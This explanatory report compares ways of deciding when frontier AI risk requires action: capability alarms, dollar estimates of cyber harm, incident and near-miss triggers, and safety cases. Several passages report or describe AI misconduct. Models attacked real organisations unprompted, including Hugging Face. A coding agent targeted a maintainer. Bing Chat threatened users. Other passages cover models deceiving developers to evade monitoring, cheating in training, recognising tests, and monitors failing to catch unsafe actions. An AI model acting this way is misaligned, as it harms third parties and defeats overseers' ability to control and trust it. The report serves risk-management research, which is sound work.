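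The ten kinds add up to $67.9 billion of extra harm a year if the public can use the model over the internet. The last step is to multiply this total by an *exposure factor*, the harm under another form of release relative to public access. The factor combines the share of attackers who can get access, how much of the capability they can still use despite the safeguards, how many attempts they can make and how often monitoring misses them, plus an allowance for leaks.

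| Form of release | Exposure factor | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, which anyone can download | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | close to 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Some rows have a range because the factor depends on the attacker. Petty criminals rarely pass identity checks, but state agents can pose as legitimate customers.

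The same model therefore adds over 10,000 times more harm with open weights than inside the company. Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. The total for public access is far above the benchmark, with or without filters. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of its public-access level to bring the model below the benchmark. Auditors could use this target to test how much exposure a company's identity checks, monitoring and security remove, not just whether the company has them.

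### How much weight the dollar figures can bear

Most of the parameters are the authors' own priors, chosen to illustrate the method. These include the numbers of extra attempts, the exposure factors and the division of the $500 billion among the ten kinds of crime, which they adjusted to reach that total. They warn against using the values in release decisions without independent validation.

The benchmark in SB 53 also refers to $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the model adds up a year of expected harm from millions of incidents. The model's largest entry is about 1.9 million extra account thefts averaging $10,000 each. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this difference and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference. It is a strict one, equal to 0.2% of the assumed damage from cybercrime without AI.

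Phishing, email fraud and other common crimes account for 73% of the total, and they have little to do with the capability that the 32-step attack tests. If the model could not carry out serious intrusions into companies at all, the total would fall only to about $49.9 billion. A much weaker model would therefore exceed the benchmark too, so an alarm set at $1 billion would have sounded long before Mythos Preview and could not have signalled that the new ability had arrived.

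The model also gives two success rates that differ sevenfold. Multiplying the estimates for each stage of an attack gives 8.4%, and those estimates come from a study of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. Simulating an attack on a network with no active defenders gives 60%. Anterola and colleagues use the 60% without resolving the conflict. Using 8.4% instead would reduce the $12 billion figure for ransomware to about $1.7 billion.

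The result for public access can hold despite errors of this size. It stays above the benchmark if damage without AI is anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion. It also stays above the benchmark if better defences cancel out all the extra common crime, which leaves about $18 billion. The numbers of extra attempts are the weakest inputs because they aren't based on measurements, but they would have to be almost 70 times too high to change the result. That would mean AI causes only about 0.2% more attempts at the main kinds of crime, rather than 10% to 20% more.

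The result for vetted users is much less certain. Suppose attempts, success rate, harm and exposure are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. The estimate of $0.32 billion becomes a range from $0.04 billion to $2.9 billion, which includes the benchmark. A developer with a dangerous model is likely to be considering release to vetted users.

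The factor for use inside the company accounts for misuse by insiders, outside break-ins and theft of the model, but not for attacks the model makes unprompted. Models at Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real organisations during testing, and none of those three risks was the cause. A factor close to zero is too low for a model that may do this unprompted.

### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks but do not assign values to its terms. For cyberattacks, analysts can, at least in principle, check all three terms against records of real attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks hardly ever happen, nobody has observed the success rate of the whole process, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate these values, but there are no records to check the estimates against.

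The available tests also concentrate on the wrong stages of an attack. Models already score close to the maximum on questions about planning. Obtaining materials, preparing a weapon and delivering it depend more on physical barriers and practical skill, and no validated test covers the whole process. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so high planning scores are weak evidence about the overall chance of success. Anterola and colleagues caution that automated laboratories and specialised design tools may be weakening the barriers at the other stages.

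The closest thing to a full test is a series of trials by Anthropic, which compared people's work with and without its models. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so these differences between models may be noise. Even a reliable doubling would be a relative increase, which is of little use for estimating expected harm without a known baseline.

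Anterola and colleagues therefore conclude that the evidence is too thin to set a number. They say a future trigger would mainly need expert estimates, with stated uncertainty, of how much AI helps at the physical and practical stages. They do not use expected harm for AI that speeds up AI research, because nothing like it has happened before. Instead, they propose acting if a model causes progress to run at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate that progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times faster.

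### Indicators of risk and of control

If risk depends on both the model and its safeguards, a developer has to measure both. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, such as a score on a hacking test. A *key control indicator* is a measurable stand-in for how well the protections work, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. A company might pair the two by deciding that if a model completes a simulated attack, its safeguards must keep the jailbreak success rate below 1%.

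This is a stricter form of the if-then commitment. It specifies a result the safeguards must achieve, and the company must explain why that result keeps the remaining risk within its limit. If the company cannot achieve the result, it pauses. Weakened safeguards can also set off the alarm on their own, for example when a new jailbreak raises the attack success rate from 0.5% to 5%.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues looked for such pairs in the published policies of 12 companies. The team, mostly from the AI risk management research organisation SaferAI, scored the policies on 65 criteria in December 2025. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk analysis, which covers risk limits and indicators, the median was 17% and the highest score was OpenAI's 28%. A company that copied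 the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 39% on risk analysis, compared with 75% on governance.

No company stated its limit as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not give the probability it would accept. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less for tracking changes in the outside world, such as attackers' skills. Most companies had the first half of the pair, usually in words, but very little of the second.

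Under several policies, developers also judged risk relative to competitors. Anthropic wrote in its policy at the time that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company counts its competitors' expected behaviour as part of the background, each can justify its own recklessness by pointing to the others'. Anterola and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the harm that would occur in a world without AI.

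The scores are based on documents, so a careful company with a vague policy does badly. Anthropic's score is for a policy version it replaced in February 2026. The criteria come from a risk-management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the assessment. Under these criteria, a company that deliberately relies on capability thresholds will lose points for that choice. But the lack of measurable targets for safeguards is a problem under the first view too, because that view relies on safeguards once a model has crossed its threshold.

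### Whether a guess is better with a number on it

The main objection to the second view is that a figure such as $67.9 billion looks precise but rests on guesses, and people may trust it more than they would trust the guesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on what counts as the state of the art, even though the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires state-of-the-art methods. The classical methods come from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail and estimate the probability of each. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI system. Well-calibrated estimates are also hard to get from experts. For rare catastrophes, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) expect in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial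 Intelligence* that the result may be a very broad range rather than a clear line.

Supporters reply that a capability threshold depends on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. Raman and colleagues note that such thresholds can implicitly encode a tolerance for risk, and Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model. For example, the shared floor that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyber capability requires nothing of a model that never completes the 32-step attack, yet they estimate that public access to such a model could add about $49.9 billion of harm a year. They say the floor does not depend on the dollar figures, but anyone who relied on it alone would still be accepting whatever harm models below it cause.

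An explicit estimate can at least be corrected. A critic who doubts that AI would cause 15% more email fraud can put in a different number and see how much the total changes. The critic can't do this with a phrase such as "meaningful uplift".

The reply is good, but the two kinds of guess are still not equally safe. The guess behind a capability threshold is made once, before anyone knows which model it will affect, and tests then show whether a model has crossed the threshold. A fresh risk estimate for each release requires new guesses just when the company most wants a particular answer. This is a reason to use risk thresholds indirectly, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

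Developers can also decide in advance how to treat a wide range. Raman and colleagues advise leaving a margin of safety and accepting thresholds that are "good, not perfect". The model available only to vetted users has a range of $0.04 billion to $2.9 billion. A cautious rule would require the top of that range to be below $1 billion, so the developer would have to cut exposure by about another two-thirds before release or find evidence that narrows the range.

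## Third view: act on observed incidents and near misses

Supporters of the third view would take the costly measures only once actual harm or a *near miss* shows they are needed, because they do not trust capability tests or risk estimates enough to restrict AI on that evidence alone. A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not.

### The case for waiting for events

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar past events, which car insurers have, or a precise model of the process, which poker players have. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so their estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. If one forecaster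 says 0.01% and another says 10%, a developer with an action threshold of 1% cannot tell from these estimates whether to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on its context. Writing a persuasive email is the same task for a marketer as for a fraudster, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them. Records of real attacks can show the circumstances in which the capability caused harm. Narayanan and Kapoor see a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI, which more capability testing would not fix.

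Their second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), discusses the harm of acting too early. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed government access to private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Automated tools for finding software flaws are a closer parallel to AI. They have outperformed unaided humans for years and anyone can download them, yet they became standard equipment for defenders. These tools would have triggered an alarm based on the ability to find flaws, and restricting them would have hurt the people protecting networks. The authors acknowledge that 15-year-olds could take down major websites for a while in the early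 days of the internet, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out restrictions based on anticipated harm, but they conclude that such restrictions need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm. They also want governments to prepare before harm occurs, an approach they call *resilience*. It includes screening orders for synthetic biology, helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their own systems, building early warning systems and requiring companies to report adverse events. Under this version of the third view, governments would delay only the restrictive measures.

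### Why a lack of incidents can mislead

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) counts Narayanan and Kapoor among those who demand too much evidence before acting. It argues that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers could learn little from a harmless failure.

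Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes in nine attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 34%, by the same calculation as for the ten-run AI tests. Engineers had warnings of the danger before any disaster, so the case is a stronger argument against waiting for harm than against acting on near misses.

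Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels. They propose starting with regulation that produces evidence, by requiring companies to disclose more about their systems and the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also support such policies. The two sides therefore agree on much of what governments should do to gather information, and disagree mainly about how much information governments need before restricting a model.

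How long it is safe to wait depends on the hazard. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Waiting carried little risk because the possible impact was seven years away and astronomers could measure the orbit before then. With AI misuse, however, evidence about what criminals do may arrive only when they do it.

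### What the law makes developers report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

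- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

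A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. Only the deception trigger can apply before any harm occurs. If someone stole the weights of a highly dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law until it led to an injury or a catastrophe.

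According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents of earlier, broader drafts by narrowing some categories "to those that actually result in harm". Actual harm is easier to verify than danger, and this rule keeps the number of reports small. But the trigger only requires a report, which is a small burden compared with pausing a training run. The smaller the burden of an action, the lower its threshold should be, and waiting for harm amounts to requiring certainty.

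SB 53 does give the state some earlier information. Large developers must publish how they set capability thresholds. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include serious harm to a person's health. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds that all four categories of serious incident require harm to have occurred, though infringements of laws protecting fundamental rights are a partial exception.

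The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was an early, prominent test of California's rule. A state emergency official told a hearing in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But a commentary by LawAI, a legal research organisation, called it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI then asked the state to require monitoring for such behaviour during training and testing.

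KTVU reported in *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) that the legislators who wrote the three states' laws called the attack a "warning shot" and urged developers to agree on a shared pace of development. The incident drew a response because of publicity, not because a trigger rule had fired.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested how well incident triggers work by writing a set of their own and applying them to ten cases. Their framework sorts incidents by the international response they need. "Escalate" means that countries must coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. An assessor works through eight criteria:

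1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is it legally excluded, for example as a military matter?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, the assessor escalates at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor considers them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale)?
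6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness affecting other systems or countries?

Severe harm that spreads across borders leads to escalation, and a near miss can lead to an alert.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
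| Users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
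| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate |
| A network of Russian-linked websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

These results do not give a hit rate or a false alarm rate. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the outcomes, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. They also chose notable incidents, so the test provides little evidence of how often the framework would escalate trivial ones.

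Two of the five escalations, for the Grok images and the psychological harm, fit the written rules poorly. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories of harm but did not reach level 4 in any, and the scale has no way to add up harm across categories. Gomez and colleagues treated each case as a cluster of related incidents and escalated it, which seems to have required judgement beyond the scale.

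They discarded the ricin case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk* (October 2026), Stephen Casper mentioned an attack in India in which, he said, people had consulted AI models about substances such as ricin. If he meant the same case, the framework missed a warning about weapons because the evidence that AI was involved came too late. The order of the criteria makes this kind of miss likely, because an assessor who discards a case at the first question never reaches the question about near misses.

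Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause existing rules to miss incidents:

- The rules wait for confirmed harm even when the danger is visible earlier.
- They assess incidents one at a time, so they miss harm that accumulates.
- They use legal definitions that developers cannot test in practice.
- They treat continuing harm as if it were a single event.

The EU's trigger for fundamental rights is hard to apply. A developer would have to list every relevant legal obligation, decide what would infringe each one, and work out how an infringement would show up in its data. SB 53's catastrophe threshold is easier to apply, but a cyber breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall well below it. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, known as DORA, fall between the two, with several moderate thresholds that include 100,000 affected clients, 24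 hours of disruption and €100,000 of losses.

### Reporting an event before the harm

A developer may see that someone has stolen a model's weights but not what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues would therefore escalate before harm when three conditions hold together:

- There is only a short time in which to intervene.
- Without action, severe and irreversible harm is highly likely.
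- No single actor can see both the risk developing and the harm it causes.

SB 53's reporting rule on stolen weights does not allow for this. The rule counts only death and bodily injury, so it is even narrower than Gomez and colleagues suggest. They quote a version that also counts property damage, but that wording comes from Labor Code section 1107, which concerns whistleblowers.

Their precedent is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require countries to report smallpox, SARS or a new type of influenza spreading among people, regardless of the number of cases. One case of smallpox does limited harm, but by the time there are many, it could be too late to contain the outbreak.

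A similar list for AI would cover events that come after a capability appears but before it causes harm. A model that can help make a weapon has a latent capability, and an enabling condition is added when it gives that help to a real user. Triggering an alarm at this point would cause fewer false alarms than triggering it on capability alone, and would still leave some time to act before any harm.

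This approach still depends on prediction. Health officials know from long experience what smallpox does if nobody contains it, but nobody has comparable experience with stolen model weights. Whoever puts weight theft on the list therefore has to estimate how likely severe harm is, which is the kind of estimate Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. But whoever lists it has to make that estimate only once, as with a capability threshold.

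### Clusters of small incidents

At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues put a single image at level 2 or 3 on their scale, but millions of them at level 4 or 5. A rule applied to each image separately would never fire, however many there were.

*Clustering* means assessing incidents with the same root cause together. DORA already requires banks and other financial firms to do this with computer failures. For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose three types of shared cause (technical, capability and contextual), each with its own time window. A cause defined as broadly as "misuse of the same chatbot" would combine thousands of unrelated complaints and raise many false alarms, while one defined as narrowly as "the same prompt used on the same day" would split up a single campaign.

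Clustering also requires someone to see enough of the incidents. If criminals spread their work across several companies' models, each company sees only part, so the companies would have to share data. But Gomez and colleagues say even perfect data from every AI developer would not have revealed the Russian influence campaigns; intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered them.

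### Alarms for a change in the rate

Some harms occur so continuously that no one can identify separate incidents. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An alarm triggered by any such harm would sound permanently and people would learn to ignore it, but excluding these harms would mean missing one that affects a very large number of people.

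Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, in which the alarm responds to an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. Financial firms already monitor fraud this way, comparing losses with a normal level and escalating when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would have to agree on categories of harm and then measure each one continuously before they could set tolerances.

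Detecting a small rise in the rate of incidents takes a large sample. Suppose a company checks a random sample of a million users each week and the normal rate is 0.07%. It expects about 700 cases, with a standard deviation of about 26. An alarm set three standard deviations above normal would sound at about 780 cases. Chance would set it off less than once in ten years, while a rise in the true rate to 0.08% would usually set it off within a week or two. With a sample of only 10,000 users, the company would expect 7 cases and the alarm would sound at about 15, so the true rate would have to roughly double before the alarm was likely to sound. Large developers have enough conversations to use this method, but public databases contain far too few AI incidents.

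The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations and found a severe potential to disempower users in fewer than 1 in 1,000, but the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. If a company recalculates its baseline every month, a slow increase like this can continue without ever setting off the alarm. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would eventually go off. Either way, the company accepts the harm already happening when it sets the baseline, so someone outside the company should probably approve that choice.

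### When near misses come too late

Near misses give useful warning when they have the same causes as a catastrophe and happen much more often. Suppose there are r near misses for every catastrophe, and both occur independently at constant average rates. The next event is then a near miss with probability r/(1 + r), and the chance of seeing at least n near misses before the first catastrophe is

(r/(1 + r))ⁿ.

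| Near misses per catastrophe | At least one comes first | At least three come first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 91% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 9% | under 0.1% |

A near miss can provide a warning only if someone detects and reports it. If there are ten near misses for every catastrophe but people report only one in five, there are just two warnings per catastrophe. The chance of getting at least one warning before a catastrophe then drops from 91% to 67%, and the chance of getting at least three drops from 75% to 30%. Waiting for more evidence is therefore especially risky when reporting is poor.

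The aviation industry learns more from near misses than the AI industry does because international rules require investigators to study them without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires near-miss reporting. AI developers see most of the early signs but have the least incentive to report them.

Cybercrime suits the third view fairly well, since attackers try the same methods many times and most attacks do limited damage. The calculation is somewhat optimistic because it assumes the rates stay constant. A new model might make a large attack possible before anyone has seen small attacks of the same kind.

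Acting on observed incidents works badly for biological attacks. Casper notes that there has been no major biological or chemical incident involving AI. Attempts of any kind are so rare that this would probably be true even if current models could already help someone cause a disaster. If the first successful attack released a disease that spread between people, it could itself be the catastrophe, and a trigger based on past incidents would have given no warning.

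## Fourth view: do not wait for an alarm, require evidence of safety first

The first three views let a developer go ahead until something sets off an alarm. The fourth requires the developer to produce evidence that the next step is safe enough before taking it.

### Why there may be no fire alarm

One of the best-known arguments against waiting is in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Of the students sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. In five of the eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it.

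Yudkowsky argues that people look to each other to see whether there is an emergency, while trying to appear calm themselves. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, which often turns out to be a drill or a fault. But the alarm makes the possible fire *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else knows. People can then leave without risking embarrassment.

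Yudkowsky argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will have no such alarm. There may be plenty of evidence that AGI is close, but no event after which everyone accepts that it is respectable to act. Even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. Yudkowsky's point was that people who wait for a signal that everyone accepts may wait until it is too late. He was not claiming in 2017 that AGI was imminent.

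This argument supports building a shared alarm as much as doing without one. If every major developer publicly agreed that a certain test result required certain safeguards, that result could create common knowledge just as a fire alarm does. The case for requiring evidence in advance also depends on the claim that some hazards will not set off any alarm.

### Hazards that nobody measures

An alarm can detect only what someone thought to measure. Suppose a developer's tests cover 70% of the serious hazards in a new model and catch 95% of those they cover. The tests then catch about 67% of all the serious hazards, though the developer may believe the figure is 95%. Better tests for known hazards would raise the 95%. Nobody can calculate the 70%, because that would require a complete list of the model's serious hazards.

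OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built tests for them.

OpenAI also expects more surprises. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published models' scores for log perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new capabilities between 0.7 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

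A monitor can also get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose a model takes ten unsafe actions a week and a monitor catches nine of them. The next model takes just as many, but its reasoning is harder to follow, so the monitor catches only three. Alarms fall by two-thirds, and the new model looks safer. The fourth view would require the developer to show that the monitor still works before treating the drop as evidence of safety.

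### Safety cases

The evidence would usually take the form of a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Six UK industries use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave an early detailed account of how to write one for advanced AI. The developer argues that the system's chance of causing a catastrophe in a particular setting over a limited period is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as release.

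To write a safety case, the developer describes the system and its setting and lists the outcomes that must not happen, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. The developer then justifies its assumptions about the setting and argues that no part of the system is likely to cause any of these outcomes, alone or in combination with other parts.

The simplest argument is from *inability*. It claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. If the latent capability is absent, the enabling conditions do not matter. The argument has six premises:

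1. A red team, a group of specialists who think like attackers, has identified ways that users or the model could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do in order to carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after extra training aimed at them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
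5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks throughout the period, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous plans, compared with the users and the model.

Clymer and colleagues single out the last premise as hard to justify. Users may build supporting software that the red team never thought of, and the developer can only argue that the resulting improvements will be small or that it will notice them in time to reassess. This is the problem of unmeasured hazards again. A safety case requires the developer to state and defend the assumption, but it does not solve the problem.

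The third premise is also harder to establish than it looks. Under an alarm system, if a model fails a test ten times, the alarm doesn't go off and the developer goes ahead. In a safety case, those ten failures are weak evidence that the model can't do the task, because they are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. The developer would need about 370 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1%.

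Developers can make this argument only for models that lack the dangerous capability, so OpenAI cannot make it for Astra's cyber abilities, for example. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely increasingly on safeguards and then on evidence that the models behave well. They also rate 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems, and none gets the top rating on all three.

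### OpenAI's requirement for training

In August 2026, OpenAI began to require evidence of safety before proceeding. Help Net Security reported that a large training run OpenAI had put on hold could resume only with more evidence of alignment. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

On 28 September, OpenAI extended the principle, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because AI models show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

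OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases, among other processes, by 18 November. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from isolated research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines ask developers to clean their training data and penalise models that try to cheat in training exercises. Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels of this recognition that block further progress. They should use their own models to attack the systems that contain them, and keep unalterable records of the models' activity. Live monitoring should be able to pause a run automatically before it leads to harm.

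Some of these measures are alarms, so a developer who must make a safety case still uses alarms but has to show in advance that they work. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply when employees or customers use the finished model. OpenAI also judges its own evidence, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### A limit that depends on monitoring

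OpenAI has proposed shared capability thresholds that would extend a similar requirement to the whole industry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. It also calls for limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes. These limits can rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow.

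The conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on *monitorability*, or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A developer that could not show that its monitors worked would have to stop at the threshold, even if the monitors had never detected a problem.

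Perplexity is useful as a partial basis for the thresholds because it doesn't refer to any particular danger. Developers can see that a model is about to pass the range they understand, even though they can't test for capabilities they haven't imagined.

Perplexity could still miss the changes that matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from step-by-step reasoning. A developer held to a perplexity limit slightly below GPT-4's score might not have had to provide any new evidence during that time. Mint's *Explained* also reports Pachocki's caution that perplexity has an unknown minimum, and that as models approach it, smaller improvements will bring larger leaps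 in ability. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow larger and larger leaps between reviews.

*OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. On the same day as OpenAI's November proposal, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for enforcement by law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that he wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models and be able to block their training or release. His proposal would give developers less room to decide that their own evidence is good enough.

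Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control* reports that he called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. He wanted the time for work on security and alignment.

### Withholding a single answer

A developer can also check individual answers before releasing them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system built around a Predictor, a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, so that it has no incentive to distort them. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely certain harms are.

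The rule uses *log-odds*. If the probability of harm is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. Let p₁ be the predicted probability of harm if the system gives the answer, and p₀ the probability if it abstains. The system withholds the answer when

log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] > α,

where α is a limit that the designers choose. With natural logarithms, an α of 0.69 means that the system withholds any answer that would more than double the odds of harm.

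The rule compares answering with abstaining because abstaining can be risky too. Suppose a doctor asks whether two drugs are safe together, and the chance of serious harm to the patient is 1% with an answer and 5% without one. Answering lowers the log-odds of harm, so the system answers. A rule that considered only the 1% might withhold the answer and leave the patient with the 5% risk. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, abstaining can trigger a safe fallback policy.

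Because the limit applies to a ratio, it can block a small increase in risk and allow a much larger one. With α at 0.69, the system withholds an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, because the odds triple. It releases an answer that raises the chance from 10% to 12%, which adds 10,000 times as much risk, because the odds rise by only 23%. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms for this reason. A designer could add a second limit on the absolute increase.

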